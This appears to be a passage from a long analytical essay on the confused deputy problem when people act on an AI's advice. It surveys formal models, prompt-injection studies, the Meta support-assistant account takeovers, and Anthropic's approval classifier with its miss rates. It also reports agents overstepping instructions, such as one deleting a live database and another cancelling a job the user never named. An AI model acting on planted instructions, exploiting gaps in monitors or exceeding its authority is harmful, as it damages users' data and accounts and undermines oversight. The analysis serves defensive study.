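To the user, this looks like any other file picker. Habitat Chronicles' *What Are Capabilities?* (2017) gives the example of Microsoft Word, which can currently do anything to any file that its user can. If Word received only an open document from the picker, it could still ruin that document but could not touch the user's other files. The storage example has the same limit, since the session protects payroll but leaves the results exposed.

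Powerboxes are in everyday use. According to Apple's *Accessing files from the macOS App Sandbox*, macOS shows the open and save panels in a separate process and gives a restricted app access to the files a person selects. Yee reports early trials of Polaris, an HP Labs system that applied the idea to ordinary Windows programs. Of 24 people who tried it, 20 found it comfortable enough for daily work. This is evidence that people will tolerate the design, but it does not measure how many attacks it stops.

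Yee would extend the method to email. Selecting a name from the system's address book would let a program email only that person, so a worm could not mail itself to strangers.

A related device, the petname, helps with names that people misread. It is a name that a user assigns to something for their own use, such as "Mom" for a telephone number. Lemmer-Webber, Miller, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *Petnames*, distinguish it from an edge name, which one of the user's contacts supplies, and from a proposed name, which arrives with a message or call and may be false. If a user has saved a petname for PayPal's real site, it will not appear at the lookalike paypa1.com, however closely the page copies the original. In the storage example, the delete screen could show the administrator's own label, "payroll", whatever the AI had called the volume.

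### When the AI fills in the choice

All these designs assume that the person makes the choice, and Seaborn says so explicitly. The picker needs a trusted path to the user, so that only the user can enter a file name and the system can tell the user's requests from the application's. The application may not even set a default path. Seaborn imagines a malicious spreadsheet that takes over the program displaying it and opens a powerbox to reach ".ssh", the folder where many people keep their private login keys. He argues that the attack should fail because the user would have no reason to choose that folder.

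An AI that talks to the user can give a reason for requesting access. It can say that a connection error comes from a damaged key and ask the user to select ".ssh" so it can look. The user then opens the picker and selects the folder. The trusted path works as designed, and the system records a free choice. A single selection can expose a lot, because Apple notes that selecting a folder on a Mac extends the app's access to the folder's contents, including nested folders.

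Yee describes the same problem in phishing, where a forged email sends someone to a false bank site. The victim clicks the link, but the attacker wrote the address behind it. Yee concludes that there is "no user act of designation on which to hang a security decision". More generally, Yee advises designers to ask how somebody specified an action, and to trace that specification to its origin, instead of asking whether the action is acceptable. If the origin is something the user did in the interface, the system can attach permission to that. When a user clicks on a file or command that an AI recommended, the specification originates in the AI's text. Yee's fallback for phishing is admonition, such as displaying typed text in red when the site is unfamiliar. Using admonition for AI requests would bring back the warnings that designation was meant to replace.

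Petnames work better, but only if the user really assigned them. A name that an AI gives to a volume is a proposed name, and a scene in *Petnames* shows how easily a proposed name becomes the user's own. A man called Ben saves a new contact, the phone suggests "Jane Nym", and he decides that this is good enough. He is right, because he knows her through her daughter. An administrator who accepts an AI's labels for 40 volumes may have no such knowledge, and the delete screen will later show the AI's descriptions as though the administrator had written them.

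The assumption fails completely when an agent operates the interface itself. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (2025) describes a test on a simulated web page that hid a payment form under a button marked "Enter the blog". OpenAI's Operator agent, which had instructions to enter the blog and summarise the latest post, clicked the button and submitted the form under the user's login. Nothing in the logs distinguished the click from a person's. Agents can also remove the protection that file pickers give. *Mind the Web* (2025) points out that a browser lets a web page reach local files only through a dialog in which the user picks them, but agents installed on the user's machine often have direct access to its files. In both cases the AI has the access and is itself the deputy. The cases are still relevant to people who act on an AI's request, because they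 show that a click or a selected file is no longer good evidence that a person chose anything.

### A definition that covers people, and the bank teller

Karp's argument rests on a likeness between two stories. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, gives a definition that covers both and says outright that either party may be a human being. Let *U* be the requester, *D* the deputy, and (*o*, *r*) the permission to carry out operation *o* on resource *r*. A confused deputy occurs when:

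1. *U* does not have (*o*, *r*);
2. *D* has (*o*, *r*);
3. *U* sends *D* a request;
4. as a consequence, *D* carries out *o* on *r*.

An administrator who deletes the payroll volume on an AI's recommendation meets all four conditions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) also defines the problem broadly, as Gallo does. Under its definition, a user lacks access to a resource, and an agent that has access uses the resource for the user. In its example, an employee asks an AI assistant for everyone's salary. The AI is the deputy there, but the test concerns only who has access to what, so it would apply equally well if an AI made the request and a person carried it out.

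The four conditions also cover a bank teller who enters a withdrawal at a customer's request, since the teller can change the bank's ledger and the customer cannot. They also cover the administrator who follows an AI's good advice and deletes a scratch volume that the AI had no permission to delete. The definition is therefore too broad to distinguish people who misuse their authority by accident from people who are doing their jobs.

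Gallo answers this kind of objection later in the paper by refining the definition. A deputy is confused when a request picks out the target and the deputy acts on that target in a way the requester had no right to cause. A requester can be entitled to cause an action that only somebody else can perform. For example, a payment service can legitimately move money that the customer could not move directly, because the customer was entitled to cause the payment. The same reply works for the teller, because the bank has deliberately decided that customers may cause withdrawals from their own accounts, which is an endorsement in Rajani and colleagues' sense. The teller becomes a confused deputy by paying a customer from somebody else's account.

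This handles the case of the teller, but it requires someone to decide what an AI is entitled to cause. A bank's account records show what each customer is entitled to cause. For an AI without access, usually nobody has written this down, and whether the person is a confused deputy depends on where the request is taken to begin. In Gallo's model, whoever begins a task selects some of their own permissions for it, and later steps may use no others. If the administrator begins the task and selects permission to delete the project's three volumes, then deleting payroll is a confused deputy attack, while deleting the results is a permitted mistake. The same distinction appeared in the session with three references. If the task begins with the AI's message, and the AI may only read, then nobody could follow its advice to delete anything without breaking the rule. The view is therefore workable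 only if the person sets the limits of the task before the AI answers.

Gallo also proves that the storage system cannot solve the problem by checking permissions in the usual way. No system can have all of the following at once:

- it decides whether to allow an action by looking only at which permissions the deputy holds;
- deputies keep permissions of their own besides those that came with the request;
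- no request can lead a deputy to misuse those extra permissions.

The administrator's case illustrates the proof. One day the administrator deletes an old payroll volume on their own initiative, and another day they delete a payroll volume because an AI named it. The login, the operation and the kind of target are the same both times, so a system that checks only permissions must allow both deletions or refuse both.

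The session with three references goes without the extra permissions for as long as the task lasts. Gallo thinks this is impractical as a general rule because services need permissions of their own. Gallo proposes instead that the system check the chain of events behind each request, with every step carrying evidence of the step that caused it. Software can pass such evidence along, but a person who reads a recommendation and then types a command breaks the chain. Gallo acknowledges a gap of this kind. The model does not specify when a deputy may start a new chain from its own permissions, so a deputy under somebody's influence could present an action as its own when somebody else caused it. The administrator does this without meaning to deceive anyone. The storage system receives a new command from a person entitled to give it, with no evidence that an AI chose the target.

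## The view that it is misplaced trust and not a confused deputy

Several people in the 2025 discussion rejected Karp's diagnosis. They thought Alice had trusted an untrustworthy adviser, and that this is a different kind of failure from the compiler's. If they are right, someone who follows an AI's bad advice has misjudged a source, and a better way of tying names to permissions will not help them much.

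### A malicious trustee

Gernot Heiser, an operating-systems researcher, wrote that Alice has made Bob a trusted party by giving him all authority over her data. If Bob abuses that position, he is "a malicious trustee". Heiser called him "essentially root", after the Unix account that is allowed to do anything on a machine. Charlie Landau argued similarly that Alice actually has a set of files that contain whatever Bob says should go there. Karp replied that Bob, unlike root, has no permission to write to any file and only tells Alice which one to write to.

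Heiser and Karp are partly arguing about different things, since Bob has no permission over the files but does have authority over them through Alice. But authority alone doesn't make somebody a trustee. The customer at Tymshare had authority over the billing file, although nobody there had decided to trust customers with it. Alice decided to let Bob choose among her 26 files, but she never decided to include her tax return, which he could reach only because her own permissions covered it. Heiser's description therefore fits the 26 files, and Karp's fits everything else Alice can write to.

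David Nicol, another participant, liked Heiser's term but tried to reduce what it describes to a confused deputy. In his example, an assassin takes a job with a pizza chain, poisons a hotel guest's order and gets past the guards because he really is the delivery driver. Nicol argues that the chain was the deputy, that the assassin confused it into hiring him, and that the guest's bodyguards should order only from pizzerias they have vetted. His argument stretches "confused deputy" to cover any bad decision about whom to trust. Capabilities would not have helped, because the chain meant to hire a driver and gave him only the access a driver needs.

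### Advice that somebody asked for

Raoul Duke argued that the difference is who starts the exchange. If he sends a print service a job that makes it overwrite the password file, the request goes one way and the service is a confused deputy. But Alice asked Bob for instructions, so she has the chance, and the responsibility, to check them before acting. He later said more bluntly that "it can only be a deputy if it is not me," meaning that people who act for themselves are responsible for the result.

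Karp told Duke, as he had told Stay, that the same argument would excuse Hardy's compiler. This is a good reply to the idea that a chance to check removes the vulnerability. It is weaker on responsibility, because Alice, unlike the compiler, can decide whom to ask and whether to act at all. But even if Alice deserves the blame for an accident, narrower permissions could still have prevented it. Duke agreed that capabilities sounded like a way to handle her case, but still denied that she was a confused deputy.

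His distinction divides the AI cases awkwardly. An administrator who asks an AI which storage volumes to delete has started the exchange. With an approval prompt, the person asked for some result, perhaps an hour earlier, but the agent decides when to come back and what to request. At Meta, the agent posted its advice on the forum without permission, and an employee followed it even though nobody had asked for the post.

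Checking also has to be repeated. John Carlson suggested that Alice test Bob's service on sample files, and test it again from time to time because Bob may update it. An AI would need retesting for the same reason, since its developer may replace the model. Such tests can reveal that Bob is incompetent, but a malicious Bob can handle the samples honestly and cheat later.

### Information and paralysis

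Nicol then asked more generally whether acting on information makes someone the deputy of whoever supplied it. He feared that answering yes would lead to "trustless paralysis", where Alice could hardly accept her own room number from anyone else.

Rajani and colleagues' strict definition supports his view. Under it, even a compiler that let customers affect their own bills was at fault. If a person would make different entries in a record depending on which of two answers an AI gave, and the AI cannot change that record itself, then at least one of the entries counts as an attack, whether the advice behind it is true or false. Without endorsement, the definition therefore rules out taking advice.

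Engineers face the same difficulty in software. In *PerMIT*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) describe a memory system for AI agents that treats web pages, files and tool output as untrusted. They note that blocking all influence from untrusted memories would also block legitimate tasks whose next step depends on something the agent has stored. Like Rajani and colleagues, they resort to endorsement.

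Karp answered Nicol with the distinction he had already made to Stay, between access control and wrong results. Nicol proposed calling a wrong result a "normal bug". Karp found "bug" too broad and wanted to focus on weaknesses that somebody deliberately exploits. An order-taker with dyslexia who writes down the wrong address makes an ordinary error. A caller who picks an address because the order-taker will misread it is exploiting a known weakness. This is still not what Karp calls "rights confusion", because the order-taker, unlike the compiler, is in no doubt about whose rights to use.

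Intent is a poor test when the adviser is an AI, because if the AI names the payroll volume, the administrator usually cannot tell whether it made a mistake, was misled or meant to do damage. It is more practical to ask whose rights the deputy used, which can be answered without knowing the requester's motives.

### Four ways to mislead a payments clerk

The four attacks that Rajani and colleagues wrote as small programs also apply to people. For example, a clerk might be able to pay anyone from a company's account and consult an AI that can read invoices but not make payments. To limit the damage from bad advice, the company restricts the clerk to 30 approved suppliers, which serves the same purpose as a limited set of references.

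The AI may read a forged invoice and give the clerk the forger's account number. The list of 30 suppliers blocks this payment, which would otherwise go through, because the forger's account is not on it. The AI could still name the wrong supplier from the list.

The AI may also write something that the clerk puts in the right place. For example, the clerk asks it for a spreadsheet formula to calculate early-payment discounts and pastes the formula into the sheet that sets the amounts. The formula is wrong, so the company pays the right suppliers too much. The list offers no protection because the clerk chose both the sheet and the suppliers.

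Sometimes the AI only influences a person's decision. Suppose a payment is on hold because the goods may not have arrived. The AI summarises the correspondence and recommends releasing the money, and the clerk does. *The LLMbda Calculus (2026)*, a formal model of AI agents, includes a milder case, in which an agent sorts incoming email into a small fixed set of categories and puts the category in its reply. Endorsing such an answer may carry an insignificant risk, depending on the scenario, because an attacker who can only choose among a few harmless tags cannot do much. But a short list of options is safe only if every option is safe, and one of the clerk's two options is to pay for goods that may not have arrived.

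The last attack relies on a payment template that the clerk runs each month. The template takes the amount from a worksheet, which the company allows the AI to fill in, and sends it to whichever supplier the template holds. If that is still last month's supplier, the money goes to the wrong supplier, even though the AI never mentioned a payee. The payment goes through because that supplier is on the approved list.

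By Karp's definition, the clerk is a confused deputy only when the AI names the payee, and in that case the list provides most of the protection. Misplaced trust better describes the bad formula and the bad recommendation, where the clerk used the right permission on the right thing but believed something false. It describes the template less well, because every amount in the worksheet may have been correct and the clerk's trust in the AI may have been reasonable. The failure came from an old reference that nobody had removed.

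### What an approval settles

In the formal model, a clerk who approves the release of the held payment endorses it, and Rajani and colleagues' guarantee does not cover endorsed steps. Once the clerk has deliberately let the AI's recommendation decide the matter, the result does not violate the definition, whether or not the goods ever arrived. To that extent the theory supports Heiser and Duke's view, since anything that goes wrong after a deliberate approval is an error of judgement, which the theory does not cover.

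Newer work makes the division of labour more exact. Kanniwadi and Myers (2026), in *Demystifying Information Flow Downgrading using the Real-Ideal Paradigm*, compare two attackers. The "real" attacker can read public data and alter untrusted data throughout the program's run. The "ideal" attacker can do only two things: supply a value at an endorsed step, and read a value at a step where the program deliberately releases a secret. Write ⟦*p* | *A*⟧ for the behaviour of program *p* when attacker *A* runs beside it. The program is secure in their sense if

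∀*A*ᵣ ∃*A*ᵢ : ⟦*p* | *A*ᵣ⟧ ≈ ⟦*p* | *A*ᵢ⟧

For every real attack *A*ᵣ there is an ideal attack *A*ᵢ with an equivalent outcome. They give a computer-checked proof that programs which obey their typing rules have this property. An auditor of such a program must still judge its endorsements and deliberate releases, but can ignore every other way an attacker might interfere.

The theory does forbid some endorsements. *Nonmalleable Information Flow (2017)* introduced a condition called transparent endorsement, under which a program may endorse a value only if whoever supplied it could have read it. Kanniwadi and Myers illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction. A bidder cannot see a rival's bid, but a careless program lets the bidder submit the rival's bid plus one and then endorses the result, so the bidder wins at the lowest possible price. Transparent endorsement rules this out. It would also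 forbid the clerk from approving an amount that the AI had copied, unseen, from a document it may not open. It would permit an amount that the AI had read correctly and then misreported, because the condition depends on what the supplier could see, not on whether the value is true.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their memory system. They prove that an untrusted value reaches a sensitive tool only after a user, or an AI model in the user's place, has confirmed that exact value on a screen that also shows its source. A computer has checked the core of the proof. But trust in their system "denotes provenance and authorization, not factual correctness", and they say they have not proved that the user cannot be manipulated. Displayed text can steer what the user types next, and the system trusts whatever the user types. False content with no hidden instruction for the display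 to expose also remains a risk. A confirmation stays valid for later use of the same value with the same tool, even in another task, so an approval can become a standing arrangement like the clerk's template.

Approval supports the trust view only when the person made the decision recorded under their name. The clerk who read the summary and released the payment decided to let the AI influence that payment. The administrator who pasted a volume's name into a delete command decided to free some space, but may never have considered that the AI could have named any of 40 volumes. Both actions left the same kind of record. If every such record counts as an endorsement, the confused deputy disappears by definition, just as a programmer could satisfy Rajani and colleagues' test by endorsing every step of a program. In cases like the administrator's, the trust view replaces the question of whether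 the person misused their authority with the question of whether they decided anything, and the formal models are built on the assumption that they did.

### What depends on the diagnosis

What a company calls the problem affects how it responds to an accident. If the clerk was a confused deputy, the company should limit what the clerk can access while acting on the AI's advice. If the clerk trusted a bad source, the company should have someone check the advice against independent sources, or rely on it less.

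| What the AI does | Effect of narrower access | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Names a forger's account | The list of suppliers blocks the payment | Compare the account number with the one on file |
| Writes a faulty discount formula | None, unless the company also caps the amounts | Work out a few invoices by hand |
| Recommends releasing a held payment | None, unless the clerk loses the power to release it | Ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived |
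| Fills in a worksheet for a template that holds an old payee | None, unless the template starts empty each month | Read the payee's name before each run |

Most of these checks depend on information that did not come through the AI. Asking the same AI again would add little, since it would read the same forged invoice. Relying on the AI less can also be sensible. Nicol recalls a pizza shop where the manager made every gluten-free order himself because he did not want to depend on an inexperienced cook when a mistake could make a customer ill.

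Companies already face a version of this problem without AI. A fraudster poses as the boss and writes to a payments clerk to order a transfer. The clerk, who has the permission the fraudster lacks, sends the money. The FBI counts such cases as business email compromise, and its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints and about $3.05 billion in reported losses for 2025, or roughly $123,000 per complaint. The category also includes other frauds, such as those in which the fraudster takes over an email account and sends the request straight to the bank. Only 135 of the complaints, with losses of about $30 million, mentioned AI.

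The FBI defines the crime as an "unauthorized transfer of funds", although a deceived clerk is entitled to make transfers. The company never authorised this use of the clerk's permission, and Hardy had the same complaint about the compiler. But the recommended remedies mostly treat the problem as misplaced trust. In *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*, the FBI tells companies to phone the requester before complying with an emailed request for payment, and to verify any change to a supplier's bank details. Verifying changes matters even to a company with a list of approved suppliers, because the list protects it only while the account numbers on it are right. In the same notice, the FBI suggests that two people sign off each transfer, which adds a check and also narrows access, because one deceived clerk can no longer send money alone.

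The comparison fails at one important point, because an AI that recommends releasing a payment need not be impersonating anyone. Phoning the boss works because the boss knows whether they gave the order, but there may be no genuine instruction to compare the AI's advice with. The clerk has to find out whether the goods arrived, and may have consulted the AI to avoid doing that.

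## The view that human judgement supplies the check programs lack

On this view, the confused deputy problem matters much less when an AI has to ask a person to act for it, because the person can think about the request. Capabilities protect deputies that cannot, such as Hardy's compiler, which accepted a customer's request to put debugging output in (SYSX)BILL. A clerk at Tymshare could have asked why the customer wanted it there, and would probably have refused, because nobody needs debugging output in the billing records.

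The argument holds only if people know things about a request that the software does not, and use that knowledge when the request arrives. These two claims need separate evidence, because someone can know which files matter and still click "allow" without reading the request.

### A support desk without staff

Stack Overflow argues for human judgement by describing what happened after a company removed people from a process. According to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Meta announced in March 2026 that it was extending its AI support assistant to all Facebook and Instagram accounts and that the assistant could reset passwords. Attackers asked the assistant to add their own email address to somebody else's Instagram account and received a password reset link.

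Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, reports from Meta's breach notice that the company notified at least 20,225 people. The attack worked on accounts without two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. It began on April 17, and Meta discovered it on May 31, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. (Stack Overflow counts the Obama-era White House account among those taken. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* reports that Meta confirmed the hack of that account but disputed that the attackers used this method.)

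According to Stack Overflow's analysis, companies never encoded much of their authorization in software. They relied on staff to check requests, and designed the rest of the system on the assumption that those staff would be there. A support worker would have sensed that something was wrong when a stranger tried to change a celebrity's recovery email. Meta put an AI assistant in that role, and nothing else in the system replaced the worker's check.

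Meta's own explanation fits this only in part. Meta said in its notice that the assistant worked as intended, but that a bug in separate code kept the system from checking whether the email address belonged to the account. Meta had therefore meant software to make this check. A support worker might have caught what the bug let through, but that is a guess. The payments clerks in the FBI's figures had discretion too, and they sent the money. Staff would probably at least have slowed the attackers down, because a support desk can handle only so many requests a day, even if everyone working there is gullible. The assistant gave away about 460 accounts a day on average.

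Stack Overflow recommends a check, outside anything the conversation can influence, that the person logged in owns the account. It doesn't recommend bringing the staff back either, though for payments, deletions and other actions that are hard to undo, it would require either human approval or a fixed rule. It advises companies to turn whatever the person in that position used to check into code before connecting an agent to anything important. That works when the system already holds the relevant fact, such as who owns an account, but it doesn't help the clerk with the held payment, who needs to know what arrived at a warehouse.

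### What only the user knows

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, make a stronger case by arguing that no system can hold all the relevant facts. They examined 21 agent products as of April 2026, along with 59 academic papers and 26 security plug-ins, and found people in the security loop of every product.

A person can be "in the loop" in several ways. In 16 of the 21 products, people set boundaries, such as which folders or networks the agent may use. In 14, they write rules for the agent, and in 15, they approve or refuse actions while it works. In the other six, people don't approve individual actions and only make decisions beforehand. None of the products relied on a model to check each action against the user's original request, an approach popular with researchers.

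Wang and colleagues think a model that checks an agent's actions lacks information that only the user has. A request like "fix this bug" does not settle whether the agent may touch a shared configuration file, and a more capable model cannot recover a preference that the user never expressed. A user who types "read the file and follow its instructions" has formally authorised any instructions an attacker put in the file. The checking model can also be misled by the same planted text as the agent it guards. A rule that allows reading only inside one project folder avoids these problems, because ordinary software can apply it without inferring anyone's intent.

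They also treat the agreement among 21 products as evidence that human participation is more reliable. That agreement weakened on August 14, 2026, four months after the survey's cut-off, when one of the products began using an AI model to approve actions by default. It was weak evidence even before then, because a company may have other reasons to ask for approval. For example, under Duke's view of Alice, a prompt moves responsibility for a bad command to the user.

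The point about missing information is stronger, and it supports the claim that people know things the software does not. It does not show that an approval prompt draws out this knowledge, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that it does. They write that a request to reorganise a program's login code can turn users into "OK-button machines" by setting off dozens of prompts, one for each file change or command.

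### One dangerous command among many prompts

The largest direct test of whether people use what they know comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the answer. It makes the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company announced that it would hand most approvals over to a classifier, a second AI system that examines each proposed action and allows or blocks it.

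To compare the classifier with people, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The experimenters changed only the displayed text, so nothing dangerous ran.

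The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic reports that the classifier stopped 800 commands that testers had let through, and that testers stopped 6 that the classifier allowed.

| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both, the pair would have stopped 943 instead of 937.

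Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate did not change. Fatigue or habit could explain the decline, but they cannot explain why testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five dangerous commands out of six.

The exact figures warrant caution, partly because Anthropic sells the product that the study favours. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so destroying a database would have had no consequences for them, and they lacked the familiarity with the code that might have made a particular name stand out. Developers working on their own projects may well do better. On the other hand, people usually take more care when they know they are being evaluated, and a dangerous command inserted into unrelated work should be easier to spot than one that an agent has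 reached by plausible steps. The study also assumes that a prompt shows what will run, which is not always true.

Comparing reviewers also requires knowing how often each wrongly blocks ordinary actions, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch everything. An earlier engineering article, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reports that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from the company's own staff.

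Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It counted serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, at the level of deleting rows from a live database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of sessions where people had approved actions by hand and 2.4% of sessions under the classifier. This comparison deals with real work, but users chose which mode to work in, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier things. Another limitation is that a model graded the harm.

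Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone proves little about whether they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts if only one in a thousand were dangerous. Users' settings are better evidence of their attitude, because turning prompts off is a choice to stop reviewing. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

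### When the agent itself has been turned

An approval prompt at least shows people when they are making a decision. Someone who acts on an AI's advice gets no such signal. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how people manage without one. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab and recruited 303 participants online, each of whom worked through three of nine scenarios with an AI agent that an attacker had compromised.

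In one scenario, participants chose a job candidate from a set of CVs, and hidden text in one CV led the agent to exaggerate that candidate's qualifications. In another, a programmer asked which software package to install, and a poisoned guide led the agent to recommend a malicious one. In a third, an AI travel agent added $10 to the price of one taxi service because an attacker had planted an instruction in a rival service's description. In these cases, the attacker needed a person to hire, install or book, so the participant was the deputy.

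After each task, Li and colleagues asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. Participants who had seen only a disclaimer at the start noticed something 8.6% of the time. They both noticed something and correctly described what the attacker had done 2.7% of the time. The difference matters because a vague suspicion may be enough to make someone stop, even though they would need more than that to find the cause.

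These percentages appear to count tasks rather than people, since Li and colleagues report elsewhere that 85 of the 303 participants noticed an attack. The paper also gives two different sets of group sizes, so the ranking of the groups is more reliable than the exact differences between their percentages.

The measure favours participants in one way, because the question itself prompts suspicion and nobody had to act on the answer. But it is also harsh on them, because several of the attacks left almost nothing on the screen to judge. For example, a participant who sees two taxi fares cannot tell that one is $10 too high without looking it up elsewhere.

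Technical expertise gave no visible protection. With only the opening disclaimer, people with advanced technical or coding experience noticed 6.8% of attacks and other participants noticed 9.6%. When the agent recommended the malicious package, none of the technical specialists noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this an "expert's paradox" and suggest that specialists concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and trust the process behind it. The overall gap is small enough to be chance, so it doesn't establish that specialists do worse, but the lack of visible protection is still a problem for a company that relies on its engineers to review what agents propose.

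Participants' trust in the agent during the task better predicted whether they noticed attacks. Those who put little trust in its output noticed 23.2% of attacks, compared with 7.0% for those who trusted it more. The effect may run in both directions, since people who spot an attack will report less trust. Participants' confidence in their own ability to find problems, which Li and colleagues measured beforehand, made no difference.

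Warnings helped, depending on their form. Only 24% of participants noticed the opening disclaimer. A reminder beside every response raised the rate of noticing from 8.6% to 20%. An alert that interrupted the work and required a click raised it to 25%, and the rate of correct descriptions from 2.7% to 17.2%.

| Task | Noticed with the opening disclaimer | Noticed with an interrupting alert |
|---|---|---|
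| Web search with invented citations | 9.8% | 50% |
| Cover letter with an odd spelling | 6.3% | 40% |
| Email agent that leaked personal data | 9.3% | 15% |
| Taxi comparison with a false price | 7.9% | 15% |

The alert helped most when participants could check the problem at a glance, and much less when they had to work through a mailbox or a set of fares. It also appeared only when the agent's output was suspicious, and outside an experiment another system would have to identify suspicious output. Participants who missed the attack often trusted the agent more afterwards, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was protecting them.

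### Whether two people are better than one

The FBI's advice that two people sign off each transfer suggests an obvious remedy. Suppose each reviewer catches a dangerous command with probability *p* = 0.136, as Anthropic's testers did, and that their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one of them catches it is

1 − (1 − *p*)² = 1 − 0.864² ≈ 0.25

Two reviewers together would catch about a quarter of the dangerous commands. Matching the classifier's 89% catch rate would take 16 such reviewers. Late in a long session, when each reviewer catches about 5%, two together would catch about 10%.

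Even these figures are probably too high, because the two reviewers' mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Both read the same prompt, and a command that looks routine to one will often look routine to the other. If both read the AI's explanation, it can reassure them both. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking. At the extreme, if the second reviewer misses everything the first misses, the pair catches 13.6%, no more than the first would alone, with twice the work.

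Anthropic's data suggest that human and automated mistakes overlap. The classifier allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the two kinds of mistake were independent, testers should have refused about 16 of those, but they refused 6. Some commands were apparently hard for both the testers and the classifier. Two people presumably have more in common with each other than either has with a classifier, so their mistakes should overlap at least as much.

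A second reviewer adds more by bringing separate information, as a warehouse manager who had seen the delivery would for the held payment.

### Fewer and larger decisions

Wang and colleagues agree that constant prompts wear people out, but they think this calls for better-designed participation. Their example is browser security warnings, which most users once ignored. Researchers then simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic, and Wang and colleagues say that both compliance and security improved a great deal.

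Anthropic's usage data offer some support for this view. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so they evidently read the plans. Plans arrive less often than permission requests, describe the work in terms the user cares about, and come before anything has happened.

But a developer may reject a plan for reasons other than danger, such as because it uses the wrong library or misses half the task. Nobody has put a dangerous step into 1,053 plans to see how many people find it, so the 39% shows that people engage with plans but not how well they protect themselves. A plan also leaves out detail. An administrator who approves "delete the project's unused volumes" has not yet seen which volumes the agent will name.

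Fewer prompts should help because testers did better early in a session. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that a sandbox, a closed-off area where the agent may act without asking, cuts prompts by 84%. A session with 100 prompts would then have 16. The reviewer would catch closer to 17% of dangerous commands than 5%, but would still approve most of them.

People could also set boundaries and write rules before the agent starts, as Alice does when she limits the files that Bob may name. In principle this is the best use of human judgement, because it relies on what people know and doesn't require them to stay vigilant through a long session.

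In practice people use their judgement to get rid of interruptions, and they draw very wide boundaries around what an agent may do. About 5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version have a rule that allows any shell command, and another 43% have rules that allow any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers much the same thing. Boundaries also tend to grow, because each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do, and Wang and colleagues found only two products with any support for narrowing the limits again. In one well-known accident, in July 2025, an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. Wang and colleagues trace this to a boundary that covered production data during development work.

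### Letting a classifier decide

Anthropic draws the opposite conclusion and hands routine approvals to a two-stage classifier. First, a fast filter allows or blocks each action, erring towards blocking. If the filter blocks an action, the model reasons at length before making the final decision. Reading files and editing inside the project folder skip the classifier. A blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

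The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The harness removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. It also removes the results of the agent's tools, where an attacker might have planted instructions. The same reasoning casts doubt on the advantage that people were supposed to have over the compiler, which is that they can ask why. When the request comes from an AI, the AI usually supplies the answer as well. The administrator who asks why the payroll volume should be deleted may be told that it holds old test data.

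The classifier also applies a rule Hardy would have recognised, treating whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier blocks this because the user had not designated that job. The drawback is that when the agent proposes to cancel a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the name in a query or made it up.

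Anthropic has measured several kinds of miss.

| Test | Dangerous actions the classifier allowed |
|---|---|
| Commands shown to the 1,053 testers | 11% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | 5.7% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, before and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | 12%, then 7% |

The 52 real actions are the most informative, although with so few cases the true rate could be between about 9% and 30%. Anthropic collected them from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it later. A person may therefore have stopped some of the actions that the classifier let through. The paid testers hardly ever caught what the classifier missed. Employees doing their own work may have done so more often, as the argument about private knowledge would predict.

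In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. In one case, a user said "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier took this as consent to overwrite the project's history. In Rajani and colleagues' terms, it found an endorsement that nobody had given. As Wang and colleagues argue, only the user knew what they had agreed to. Being better at recognising dangerous commands would not have given the classifier that knowledge.

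Their worry that one model cannot safely guard another also remains, though Anthropic has reduced it by not showing the classifier tool results. In an outside evaluation commissioned by Anthropic, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the classifier running. This is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the company's latest models even with the approval checks switched off.

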